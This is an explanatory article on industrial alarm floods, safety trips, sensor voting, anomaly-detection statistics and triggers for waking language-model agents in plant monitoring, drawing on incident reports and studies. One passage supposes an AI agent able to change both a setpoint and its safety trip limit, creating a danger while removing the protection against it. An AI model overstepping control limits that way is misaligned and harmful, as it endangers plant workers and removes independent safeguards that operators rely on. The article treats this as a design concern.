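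The last cause is that pipes, heat and control loops connect the equipment, so one fault disturbs many measurements, each of which may correctly set off its own alarm. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. By the usual definition, a flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. Deadbands and delay timers remove repeated alarms, but they can't remove a flood in which every alarm is accurate.

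One such flood at the Shandong plant began with a high-pressure alarm in the main steam line at 23:36 on 24 January 2014. The operators adjusted the coal feed in the wrong direction, and the pressure kept rising while the water in the boiler drum fell. When they realised their mistake, they shut down two coal mills. The pressure then dropped so sharply that the water level rose quickly to its upper limit, and a trip shut down the whole generating unit. The sequence lasted 13 minutes and set off 80 different alarms. An agent woken by each alarm would have received 80 tasks for what was largely one problem. To avoid this, it would need a rule that groups related alarms into a single event and adds later ones to the same task.

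### Alarm-rate targets

The main standards for alarm systems are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets as an average of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator's console, no more than ten in any ten minutes, and less than 1% of the time in flood. The average is low because, according to the guidance, an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement start to recover. The targets also allow fewer than five stale alarms (those that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours). About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that high-priority alarms stand out.

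Actual rates can be far higher. The table compares the targets with the rates at the Shandong unit over a month and at an oil refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on the day of a fatal fire.

| Measure | Target | Shandong unit, March 2014 | Toledo refinery, 20 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | About 1 | 119 | About 52 over nearly 12 hours |
| Highest number in 10 minutes | 10 | 342 | 281 |
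| Time in flood | Under 1% | The whole month | Nearly 12 hours before the fire |

The targets apply to one operator's console, and the plants' figures may cover more than one. But splitting the alarms among a few operators would not bring either plant close to the target. The Shandong unit had 19 alarms even in its quietest ten minutes.

A monthly average can also hide a dangerous day. One percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target for time in flood even if one operator was overwhelmed for almost a whole shift. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) points out this gap and recommends that ISA-18.2 set targets for individual floods, including their length and peak rate. ISA intends to do so, according to the board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The board also reports that the refinery's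 new owner now measures floods daily as well as monthly.

The same problem affects the limits that designers put on an agent. A limit of 1,000 calls a month would still allow all 1,000 to arrive in one hour, when the plant is in trouble and each call matters most. The agent also needs a limit for short periods, and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

### What operators could not see at Milford Haven and Toledo

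On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude oil unit, and during the morning operators shut down all the cracking company's units except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Roughly five hours later, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from that unit and exploded.

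*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises an investigation by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. A faulty valve had closed the outlet of a vessel while pumps kept sending flammable liquid into it. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, a tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas. The flare system wasn't designed for so much liquid, and an outlet pipe on its collecting drum broke. A source about 110 metres away ignited the escaping cloud.

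The control system showed the faulty valve as open. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, so they didn't help operators notice that liquid was entering the vessel without leaving it. Alarms kept arriving, but too fast for anyone to investigate them. According to Wang and colleagues, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds.

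HSE also blames poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Better alarm settings alone would therefore not have made the plant safe. An AI agent could have read 275 alarms in time, but it would have received the same false valve position. To find the fault, it would have had to check that signal against the flows into and out of the vessel.

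The Toledo fire followed a similar course 28 years later. Liquid naphtha, a flammable product of crude oil, overflowed from one vessel to another until it reached a drum that normally held only gas. Two workers opened the drum to drain it, a cloud of vapour ignited, and both men died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators had received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reports a peak of 281 alarms in ten minutes.

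The investigation shows how repeated alarms can hide a useful one. In the last 75 minutes, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six of those sources produced 47% of them. The most frequent alarm was for high flow into the fuel gas drum, which was a clue to where the liquid was coming from. At 6:30 p.m. it came on 22 times in one minute. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily silenced the two high-level alarms on another vessel as it filled with naphtha. Temporary silencing is a standard feature meant for alarms that the operator already knows about.

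The board concluded that fuller use of techniques such as deadbands and delay timers would have made the flood of alarms more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the flow. That is plausible, since so many of the alarms were repeats, but the outcome would still have depended on people under heavy pressure. Safety+Health's *Fatal chemical release prompts safety board’s call for ‘preventive safeguards’* reports that the board also concluded that companies should identify engineering controls that can prevent an overflow.

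### Safety trips and their independence

A safety trip is a control of this kind. A protection system called a safety instrumented system carries it out. In the tank plant, this system would cut off the steam at 70 °C, even if the temperature controller was still signaling for heat.

The trip has to work when ordinary control has failed, so the two should share as little as possible. If the temperature controller and the trip used the same sensor, and that sensor stuck at 60 °C, the controller would keep heating the water and the trip would never fire. Giving the trip its own sensor, logic unit and steam valve removes this weakness. At Milford Haven, a separate level sensor that stopped the feed pumps when the vessel was nearly full would not have depended on the false valve position. Likewise, if an agent could change both the setpoint and the trip limit, one bad decision could cause the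 danger and remove the protection against it. An attacker who gained access to both systems could do the same deliberately.

The operators still need to know what the protection system is doing. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the current edition of IEC 62682, therefore covers alarms from safety instrumented systems as well as from ordinary control systems. An agent also needs to know when a trip has fired, or it might mistake the closed steam valve for a fault and try to restore the heat.

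A spurious trip, one that fires when nothing is wrong, does far more harm than a false alarm. It stops production, wastes partly processed material, and cools hot equipment suddenly. Losing one unit can also trip others. The plant then has to restart, which is demanding in itself. Toledo met the ISA-18.2 alarm targets in most months of 2022, but not in July and August, when units were starting up. Frequent spurious trips also tempt staff to bypass the protection, which leaves the plant unprotected when a real fault occurs.

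### Voting among sensors

Designers can reduce spurious trips by installing several sensors and requiring some of them to agree. A two-of-three arrangement, for example, trips the plant only when at least two of the three sensors signal a trip, whereas in a one-of-two arrangement either sensor can trip it alone.

Suppose each sensor fails and falsely signals a trip 0.1 times a year, for example by suddenly reading 100 °C, and staff find and repair the fault within 8 hours. A single sensor then causes 0.1 spurious trips a year. Two sensors in a one-of-two arrangement cause 0.2, because either failure is enough to cause a trip.

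With two-of-three voting, a spurious trip requires a second sensor to fail while the first is under repair. Together, the three sensors fail 0.3 times a year. Each repair takes 8 hours, or about 0.0009 of a year, during which the two remaining sensors fail at a combined rate of 0.2 a year. The spurious trip rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.0009, or about 0.00005 a year, which is about one trip every 18,000 years.

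Sensors can also fail in the opposite direction, for example by staying at 60 °C while the water boils. If each sensor has a 1% chance of being in that state when the plant needs a trip, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Sensors that must agree | Spurious trips per year | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.1 | 1% |
| One of two | 0.2 | 0.01% |
| Two of two | 0.00002 | 2% |
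| Two of three | 0.00005 | 0.03% |

One-of-two voting gives the best protection against a missed trip but causes the most spurious trips, and two-of-two does the reverse. Two-of-three is a good compromise but needs a third sensor. It can also keep protecting the plant while one sensor is being repaired.

These figures cover only the sensors. If the shut-off valve sticks open, the trip fails no matter how many sensors agree. Designers therefore also have to calculate how often the logic unit and the valve fail, and test both regularly.

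The figure of one in 18,000 years depends on the failures being independent, just as the delay timer's 13 years depended on independent noise. Three identical sensors may share a manufacturing defect, a blocked pipe, a power supply or a technician who miscalibrates them all. If only 5% of failures affect all three at once, these alone cause 0.005 spurious trips a year, about 90 times the calculated rate. They also raise the chance of missing a real danger from 0.03% to about 0.08%. If a failed sensor goes unnoticed for a month instead of 8 hours, two-of-three voting also gives about 0.005 spurious trips a year.

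Designers can make sensors less likely to fail together by using different types, mounting them at different points and having different people calibrate them. Three copies of one AI model that vote on the same readings would share both their training and their inputs, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate sensors.

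## Anomaly triggers

Suppose the heated tank develops a slow leak. The level loop opens the inlet valve slightly and holds the water at 5.0 m, so the level alarm stays off. The valve opening and the pump's flow remain within their usual ranges. Only their combination is unusual, because the valve lets in more water than the pump takes out. An anomaly trigger compares new data with a model of how the measurements normally vary together, so it can wake an agent for such a fault.

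Feedback control often hides faults. Controllers hold the controlled measurement steady while the effects of a fault move into valve positions, flows and heating power, as *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan et al., 2026) explains in its study of a small distillation plant. Detectors therefore need the controllers' commands as well as the process measurements.

### From a model of normal behaviour to a firing

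Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, describe a detector as a sequence of three steps:

r = y − ŷ

s = g(r)

fire if s > τ

A model predicts ŷ, the readings that a healthy plant would give. The residual r is the actual readings y minus this prediction. A scoring rule g combines the current residuals from all the sensors, and sometimes earlier residuals, into a single number s. The trigger fires when s exceeds the limit τ.

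One common score is the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures how unusual a combination of residuals is:

D² = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here μ is the average residual in normal operation, and the matrix Σ records how much each residual varies and how closely they vary together. For two residuals a and b, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, this becomes:

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

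In the tank, the valve opening and the pump's flow normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of, say, 0.95. On a busy day, both might be 1.5 standard deviations above average, which gives a D of 1.5. With a leak on a quiet day, the valve opening might be 1.5 standard deviations above average while the flow is 1.5 below. Neither reading would set off an alarm with limits at three standard deviations, but D is 9.5.

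*Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* (Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar, 2025) distinguishes point, contextual and collective anomalies. A temperature reading of 90 °C in the tank would be a point anomaly, and an ordinary limit would catch it. A reading of 55 °C is a contextual anomaly if nobody has scheduled a cleaning job. An hour of readings at exactly 60.0 °C is a collective anomaly, because each reading is normal but a working sensor's readings always vary slightly.

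### Adding up small deviations

Some faults are too small to stand out in any single reading. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of later work on the same problem. To detect an upward shift, the test keeps a running total S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

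A cumulative sum (CUSUM) trigger fires when a running total S exceeds a limit h. Each reading adds z − k to S, where z is the reading's deviation from normal in standard deviations and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from building up. If S falls below zero, it is reset to zero. Suppose a tank is normally at 60 °C, its noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and k is 0.5. If S starts at 0, readings of 61.2, 60.3, 61.8 and 60.9 °C change it to 0.7, 0.5, 1.8 and 2.2 in turn. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects downward shifts.

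Designers usually set k to half the smallest shift worth detecting. This makes each step proportional to the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the reading would be with and without the shift. They then choose h from the average run length, the expected number of readings before the test fires. The run length should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift, according to the documentation for SAS statistical software.

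For a shift of one standard deviation and a k of 0.5, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives both lengths. With b = h + 1.166:

Average readings before a false alarm ≈ 2(eᵇ − b − 1)

Average readings to detect the shift ≈ 2(b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ)

Raising h therefore lengthens the delay proportionally but makes false alarms exponentially rarer. The table shows this tradeoff for the tank's temperature sensor, which takes one reading a second, and compares CUSUM with two of the earlier alarm rules.

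| Rule | False alarms at 60 °C | Average readings to detect 61 °C | Average readings to detect 64 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 63 °C | 117 a day | 44 | 1.2 |
| Three in a row above 63 °C | One in 13 years | 87,000 (about a day) | 4.3 |
| CUSUM with h = 5 | 92 a day | 10 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM with h = 10 | One in 39 hours | 20 | 3.4 |
| CUSUM with h = 15 | One in 8 months | 30 | 4.8 |

The delay timer works very well for a jump to 64 °C but is nearly useless for a one-degree shift. CUSUM with an h of 15 detects the small shift in half a minute and is only slightly slower than the timer on the large one. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no other rule has a much shorter worst-case delay. The proof assumes that readings are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. As with delay timers, noise that persists from one reading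 to the next causes many more false alarms than the table shows.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, instead decides once between two explanations of the data. It adds up the log-likelihood ratio of every reading x:

Λ = Σ ln(f₁(xᵢ) / f₀(xᵢ))

The function f₁ describes readings during the fault, and f₀ describes normal readings. The designer chooses α, the probability of a false alarm, and β, the probability of missing the fault. The test signals a fault when Λ reaches ln((1−β)/α) and a normal process when Λ falls to ln(β/(1−α)). Otherwise, it takes another reading. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the two limits are 2.89 and −2.25, and the test takes about four or five readings to decide whether the tank is at 60 °C or 61 °C.

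That speed suits a one-time check, such as whether a pump is healthy after a repair. For continuous monitoring, the test has to restart after each verdict of "normal", and each restart adds another chance of error. On the tank, a test lasting four readings would run about 21,600 times a day and, with α at 5%, give roughly 1,000 false alarms.

### Learned detectors

Both tests require a description of normal readings. For data as complex as pump vibration, engineers can instead train a model on recordings of healthy operation. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses each window of data into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. Training makes it good at rebuilding healthy vibration, so a large error suggests a pattern that was absent from the recordings. Other networks forecast the next reading and use the forecast error as the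 score. Principal component analysis (PCA) also compresses and rebuilds the data, but uses only linear relationships. None of these methods requires examples of faults, which are scarce in most plants. Engineers can also apply a CUSUM test to any of these scores.

The anomalies a detector misses depend on what its score measures. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on recorded data from a simulated chemical plant and a real liquid-sodium test loop, with the data altered to imitate attacks. One detector scored how fast each measurement was changing. It did no better than chance at detecting a constant offset on the real loop. It also gave sensors frozen at a wrong value lower anomaly scores than healthy ones, because a frozen sensor has no noise. PCA, which compares levels, separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly.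 Combining two detectors is therefore most useful when they measure different things.

Blakely also tested a simple limit alarm. It produced no false alarms, but its median detection rate was zero at the three lower severity levels and 11% at the highest. The milder disturbances were designed to stay within the limits, so their detection rate was bound to be low. The result at the highest level is more informative because those disturbances could exceed the limits, but most did not.

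### Faults and legitimate changes

An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar the readings are. If the operators switch the tank to 55 °C for a new product, the readings may be as unfamiliar as those from a failing steam valve. If both produce the same score, no limit can separate them.

Industrial plants make such changes routinely. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, in three legitimate modes. The ratio of its two products is 50:50, 90:10 or 10:90, and each mode has its own typical flows, pressures and temperatures. A detector trained on one mode has no data showing that the others are normal. Adding the current product or setpoint to the detector's inputs helps, but only with recorded changes that the training data cover. Hartung and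 colleagues note that expected behaviour in their distillation plant could look abnormal to an outsider.

Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar separate detection, interpretation and intervention. Interpretation uses past records and expert knowledge to decide whether an anomaly is harmless. They found that automation mostly stops at interpretation, and people still choose and carry out the response. An agent can do some of the interpretation by checking the production schedule, the maintenance log and neighbouring sensors. Until it has made these checks, a trigger gives it reason to investigate but is weak grounds for an intervention such as moving a valve.

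### Why most firings can be spurious

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. Suppose a detector checks the tank's pump once a minute, using a one-minute window of vibration data, and one window in 10,000 comes from a faulty pump. The detector flags 99% of the windows from a faulty pump and 1% of those from a healthy one.

Among 10,000 windows, which take about a week, there is on average one faulty window, and the detector almost always flags it. It also flags about 100 of the 9,999 healthy windows. The probability that a firing is genuine is:

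(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0098

With 1,440 windows in a day, the trigger fires spuriously about 14 times a day and genuinely once a week, so only about 1% of firings are genuine.

People tend to look only at the 1% error rate and overlook how rare the fault is. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate fallacy for computer intrusion detection in 2000, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). Practitioners still run into it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later traced to the same fallacy.

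Reducing false positives helps far more than catching more faults. Catching 100% of faulty windows instead of 99% would leave the share of genuine firings at about 1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about half. A second check by the agent could achieve the same improvement if it were as accurate as the detector and made independent errors. But an agent that reads the same vibration data may repeat the detector's mistakes.

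Real faults also last longer than a minute. If the detector must flag three windows in a row, independent errors would cause a false trigger only about once in two years. But an unusual but healthy condition, such as a second pump running nearby, can last for hours and cause a false trigger despite this rule.

The same arithmetic makes results from research testbeds look better than plant operators should expect in practice. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) lists the share of anomalous data in three widely used datasets. SWaT comes from a small water treatment plant, WADI from a water distribution system connected to it, and HAI from industrial equipment combined with a simulated power plant. The last column shows how the pump's detector would perform at each share.

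| Data | Share that is anomalous | Share of firings that would be genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Pump example | 0.01% | 1% |
| HAI | 4.0% | 80% |
| WADI | 5.8% | 86% |
| SWaT | 12.1% | 93% |

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) listed four faults in benchmarks that made much of the field's apparent progress doubtful. One was an unrealistic density of anomalies.

### When to call a language model

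Spurious firings are especially costly when each one starts a large language model. Wang's July 2026 study treats the timing of these calls as a decision problem. The trigger, which relies on a small neural network to screen the readings, makes a call when:

R(Hₜ) ≥ θ

Hₜ is the history of readings, predictions and uncertainty estimates up to time t, R turns that history into a measure of risk, and θ is the limit. R is the running total S in CUSUM, Λ in Wald's test, and the probability of an anomaly given the data so far in a Bayesian trigger. Because all these triggers share one form, the same method can adjust θ for each of them. The form is little help in judging which trigger is good, however, because almost any yes-or-no rule fits it with a suitable choice of R.

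Wang also proves a minimum interval between calls. In this version, s measures how far the small network's internal state is from a normal reference, and the trigger fires when:

s > δ + σ(t − t_last)

The limit starts at δ after each call and rises by σ per step until the next. If s can change by at most L per step, and each call leaves s at or below δ₀, where δ₀ < δ, then calls are at least (δ − δ₀)/(L − σ) steps apart. In Wang's tests, the shortest observed intervals were 1.6 to 2.2 times this bound.

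The guarantee is weaker than in event-triggered control, where each new command resets the error to zero. Calling a language model does not repair an engine, so s may stay above δ while a fault persists. The guaranteed time between calls can also be very short. One percent of the changes in risk that Wang measured were larger than 4.5 per step. With L at 4.5, σ at zero and a reset to zero, even the highest δ tested, 5.0, guarantees only 1.1 steps. Wang's triggers also had a fixed waiting time of five steps between calls, which is a simpler way to prevent rapid repeats.

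The rising limit can also cause the trigger to miss faults. Suppose δ is 1 and σ is 0.01 per minute. After a quiet day, the limit has risen to 15.4. A fault that then raises s to 10 and holds it there would never trigger a call, because the limit is already above 10 and keeps rising. The trigger is thus least sensitive after a long healthy period, which is the usual state of a well-run plant. Setting σ to zero removes this problem, and a waiting time can still restrict repeated calls.

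Wang also proves that calling at a fixed risk limit is the best possible policy if risk tends not to fall as an engine deteriorates. Wang checked this condition on simulated data. In the last 50 cycles before failure, risk rose by an average of 0.006 per step, and 52.4% of the changes were increases. A trend this weak could easily arise by chance (p = 0.20), as Wang acknowledges. A fixed limit may still work well, but these data provide little support for the assumption behind the proof.

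A further result concerns calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk on many occasions, about 20% of those occasions turn out to be critical. Suppose the stated risk is never wrong by more than ε, and the trigger fires when it exceeds θ. Wang proves that the probability of missing an event, given that it is critical, is at most:

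min{1, (θ + ε)/p}

where p is the overall probability of a critical event. In the pump example, p is 0.0001, so guaranteeing that the trigger misses no more than 5% of faulty windows would require θ and ε to total at most 0.000005. The best-calibrated method in the study, a group of five networks, had an average error of 0.061. The largest error cannot be smaller than the average, so with that method the bound exceeds 1, and says nothing, whenever critical events make up less than about 6% of the data.

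The experiments give more useful guidance than the proofs. Wang compared eight definitions of risk on C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of aircraft engines that run until they fail, with 21 sensor channels. To keep misses below 5%, the anomaly score alone required calls on 6.2% of steps, while adding the model's uncertainty to the score raised this to 25%. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to when an engine needed attention.

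Wang then compared whole strategies, weighting one missed event the same as ten calls. The best was LinUCB, a contextual bandit, a program that learns from experience how to set the limit in different circumstances. It missed 3.2% of events and called on 8.9% of steps. Its weighted total of misses and calls was 63% lower than CUSUM's. Periodic and random calls with a 5% budget detected almost nothing.

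The comparison with CUSUM is not quite fair, because the classical triggers ran at default settings and Wang reports that tuning improved them substantially. A tuned limit on the anomaly score, which triggers on 6.2% of steps and misses under 5% of events, also performs about as well as the bandit and is much simpler to inspect. The failure of periodic calls probably depends on how the study counted misses. Calls made every 20 steps must occur at least twice in the last 50 cycles of an engine's life, so they could hardly miss a whole deterioration. They would miss most of the individual critical steps, but a maintenance team may need only one warning.

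A monitor that runs once a minute would make 128 calls a day if it called on 8.9% of steps. The simulation also makes any trigger look better, because every engine in it eventually fails. In a plant where faults are as rare as in the pump example, nearly all of those calls would concern healthy equipment.

The calls produced 1,600 diagnoses, 92.9% of which scored at least 0.75 out of 1. The score depended on whether a diagnosis cited sensor values, listed indicators, stated a plausible confidence and matched the severity of the anomaly score, but not on whether it named the correct cause. In 99 cases the model rated the severity as low or medium although the anomaly score was high. Wang suggests escalating such cases automatically.

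### Drift and adaptive limits

Normal behaviour shifts as filters clog, seasons change and operators alter setpoints. Engineers call this drift. A detector with a fixed model then begins to flag healthy operation as anomalous.

Shi and colleagues measured how often five anomaly detectors flagged normal readings. They set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on normal training data, so about 1% of later normal readings should have exceeded it. On SWaT, four of the detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings in the test period. The fifth, GeCo, which derives equations for the process from normal data, flagged 1.3%.

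Some of the four detectors still ranked attacks well above normal data. NSIBF, for example, needed little more than a new limit. Recalculating the limit from a moving window of the previous 12 hours lowered its false positive rate to 3.3%, and it caught 71% of attack readings. With the same change, GDN still had a false positive rate of 10.4% and caught only 16% of attack readings.

Updating the model of normal behaviour is also risky, because the new data may contain a fault. SWaT includes an attack that lasts ten hours, and a 12-hour window can contain much of it. Updating reduced GeCo's AUC on SWaT from 0.89 to 0.52. AUC is the probability that a random attack reading scores higher than a random normal one. On WADI, where normal operation had changed abruptly, updating raised the AUC of three detectors by 0.20 to 0.34.

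Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average AUC was 0.751 with no updates and 0.759 with constant updates. It rose to 0.809 when Shi and colleagues updated only the detectors whose scores had stayed high for most of the recording. That policy used the complete recording, which a live system would not have. It also worked poorly on data from batch processes, where only 5 of the 17 recordings selected for an update improved.

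An adaptive limit can miss a slow fault completely. Suppose a pump's vibration rises from 2 mm/s by 0.02 mm/s a day as a bearing wears, and the trigger fires when the latest reading is 0.5 mm/s above the average of the previous 30 days. The average rises at the same rate and stays about 0.31 mm/s below the latest reading, so the vibration could double in 100 days without firing the trigger. A fixed limit at 2.5 mm/s would fire after 25 days, so it is worth keeping a fixed limit alongside any adaptive one.

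*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied gradual sensor errors, or drift, in four simulated robots. Each robot's monitor predicted the next sensor readings and scored the prediction error. As drift became faster, detection rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100%. Below that transition, the monitor treated drift as normal variation. Larger prediction models did not move the transition. Some drift was fast enough to make a one-legged robot fall after an average of 25 time steps, but the detectors needed about 50 time steps of data. That robot also fell in about half of the runs that had almost no drift, so the result applies mainly to systems with little margin for error. Such systems may benefit more from a fast fallback than from a better detector.

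Designers have tried to separate drift from faults by modelling both. The system in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) keeps several patterns of normal behaviour and can activate, retire or revive each one. This prevents an occasional, recurring anomaly from gradually being absorbed into a single average. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) proposes suspending anomaly decisions after a change of operating regime and retraining on the new conditions before resuming. If the apparent change is actually a fault, however, this procedure disables the trigger and then trains it to accept the fault. A person or an independent record should confirm the change first, and the fixed alarms and safety trips should stay active throughout.

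A bandit algorithm can also adjust the limit using feedback. In Wang's tests, it settled on a suitable limit within 103 steps of a gradual change and 142 steps of a sudden one, faster than the two other adaptive methods. But the language model's diagnosis also affects the limit, so if it understates the severity of a fault, the trigger could become less likely to fire again for the same fault.

### Performance on industrial data

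Detectors usually do worse on real plants than on simulations. Hartung and colleagues tested 30 methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on three datasets from their distillation plant. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are genuine) and recall (the share of anomalous data that the detector flags) into a number between 0 and 1. The methods averaged 0.859 on the simulation and 0.532 on the plant, where none exceeded 0.718. The plant's sensors were 5 to 20 times as noisy as the simulated ones, its faults developed gradually, and its controllers partly masked them.

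Even 0.532 may be optimistic for everyday operation, because anomalies made up 25% to 41% of the plant's test data, and a high share of anomalies makes a good score easier to get. On the dataset with 41%, a trigger that fired constantly would get an ordinary F1 score of 0.58. This is not directly comparable with 0.532, because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that penalises such long firings.

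Blakely measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what a control room could tolerate. On the simulated plant, the best classical detector caught every altered reading in six of seven kinds of disturbance. On the sodium loop, detection of one of those six, an artificial oscillation in the flow, fell to 6%. The best neural detector caught at least 89% of altered readings in two kinds of disturbance on the simulated plant, but no more than 12% in any kind on the sodium loop. No detector on either plant caught a replay of old readings, since replayed readings look normal by definition.

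The two studies differ on which methods are best. In Hartung's tests, neural networks beat the classical methods on all three real datasets, with an average F1 of 0.624 for the best neural network and 0.562 for the best classical method. In Blakely's tests, classical methods clearly did better. *Position* (2024), a critique of the field, also found that PCA beat more complex networks on SWaT and WADI. Hartung and colleagues tuned each method to each dataset, while Blakely used one fixed configuration throughout, which may have put the neural networks at a disadvantage. Blakely's sodium loop was also in steady operation for 96% of the recorded segments, and Blakely expects learned models to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products. A plant therefore needs to test detectors on its own records rather than rely on published rankings alone.

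### How scoring rules inflate results

Many published scores are also too high because of how researchers calculated them. For years the standard method was point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Researchers reasoned that one alert may be enough for an operator to respond. But *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) shows that the adjusted recall is the same whether the alert comes at the start of the anomaly or near the end, when it may be too late.

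Point adjustment also gives high scores to random guessing. Suppose a detector flags 1% of readings at random, and each attack lasts 600 readings. The chance that at least one flag falls within a given attack is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%, so point adjustment counts nearly every attack as fully detected. On SWaT, where 12.1% of readings are anomalous, this would raise the detector's F1 from 0.02 to 0.96. Scores for real detectors can also rise sharply, as in an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) where F1 goes from 0.32 to 0.85.

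Researchers have since introduced stricter measures, though some are still lenient. Affiliation F1, for example, gives credit for flags that are close to an anomaly in time. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that random scores on SWaT reached an affiliation F1 of 69 out of 100, higher than PCA's 61.5. The random scores had an AUC of 50, which is chance level, while PCA had an AUC of 92.

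Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested how far researchers could inflate the newer measures by running a random detector several times and reporting only the best result. The random detector succeeded on a data series if it scored at least 90% as high as the best real detector. With one run, it succeeded on at most 11% of the 250 series under any of the new measures. With the best of 41 runs, it succeeded on 98% under affiliation F1 and about 60% under ordinary AUC, but only 8% under measures based on precision and recall across all thresholds. Lyu therefore recommends the precision-recall measures and asks researchers to state how many runs they made.

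Unlike these scores, Blakely's method lets operators work out how often the trigger will interrupt them, because it fixes the false positive rate first and then measures detection. For a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

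## Language-model agents woken by events

If a detector gives three false alarms a day, it is practical to start a large language model each time. The model is still slow for plant control. In the laboratory tests below, it took from a few seconds to more than a minute to choose an action, and the process kept changing in the meantime.

### Polling, subscriptions and gates

The simplest way to wake an agent is polling, which means calling the model at fixed times and letting it decide whether anything needs doing. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a desktop assistant that checks its user's activity every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. Each check requires a model call, even if the assistant then stays silent.

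Polling is more practical for slow processes. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, prompted an agent every ten minutes while it ran an air-drying plant. Each prompt included about 45,000 characters of knowledge about the plant, so the agent would process 6.5 million characters in a full day. With a prompt every 15 seconds, it would process 259 million.

With a subscription, other software watches the plant and publishes a message when a defined event occurs, such as a tank reaching its high level. The agent receives only the kinds of message it subscribes to and does nothing in between. But someone has to define the events in advance. If nobody has defined one for a valve that lets water through when it should be shut, the agent stays idle until the tank's level triggers an event.

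A gate is a model or rule that takes little compute. It checks every reading and wakes the language model only when a score passes a limit, as in Wang's engine monitor. It can respond to combinations of readings that nobody listed in advance. However, the language model never receives the readings that the gate rejects, so it can't correct the gate's misses.

| Method | Cost while nothing happens | What it can miss |
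|---|---|---|
| Polling | A language-model call at every check | Anything that starts and ends between checks |
| Subscription | Ordinary monitoring software | Faults that nobody defined as events |
| Gate | A small model or rule on every reading | Faults that score below the limit |

A plant can combine subscriptions for known faults, a gate for unfamiliar ones, and an hourly poll as a backup. The poll would also reveal a subscription that had stopped working.

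### A gate for a desktop assistant

Liu and colleagues built a gate for an assistant that follows a person's work on a computer and offers help. The gate stores recent activity as a graph. It links each event, such as an edit or a web search, to the files, applications and pages involved, so ten edits of one script connect to the same file. A small neural network passes information along these links, then estimates the probability that this is a good moment to help and scores the relevance of each item connected to the event. When the probability reaches 0.5, the language model starts with the recent history and up to 20 scored items in its prompt.

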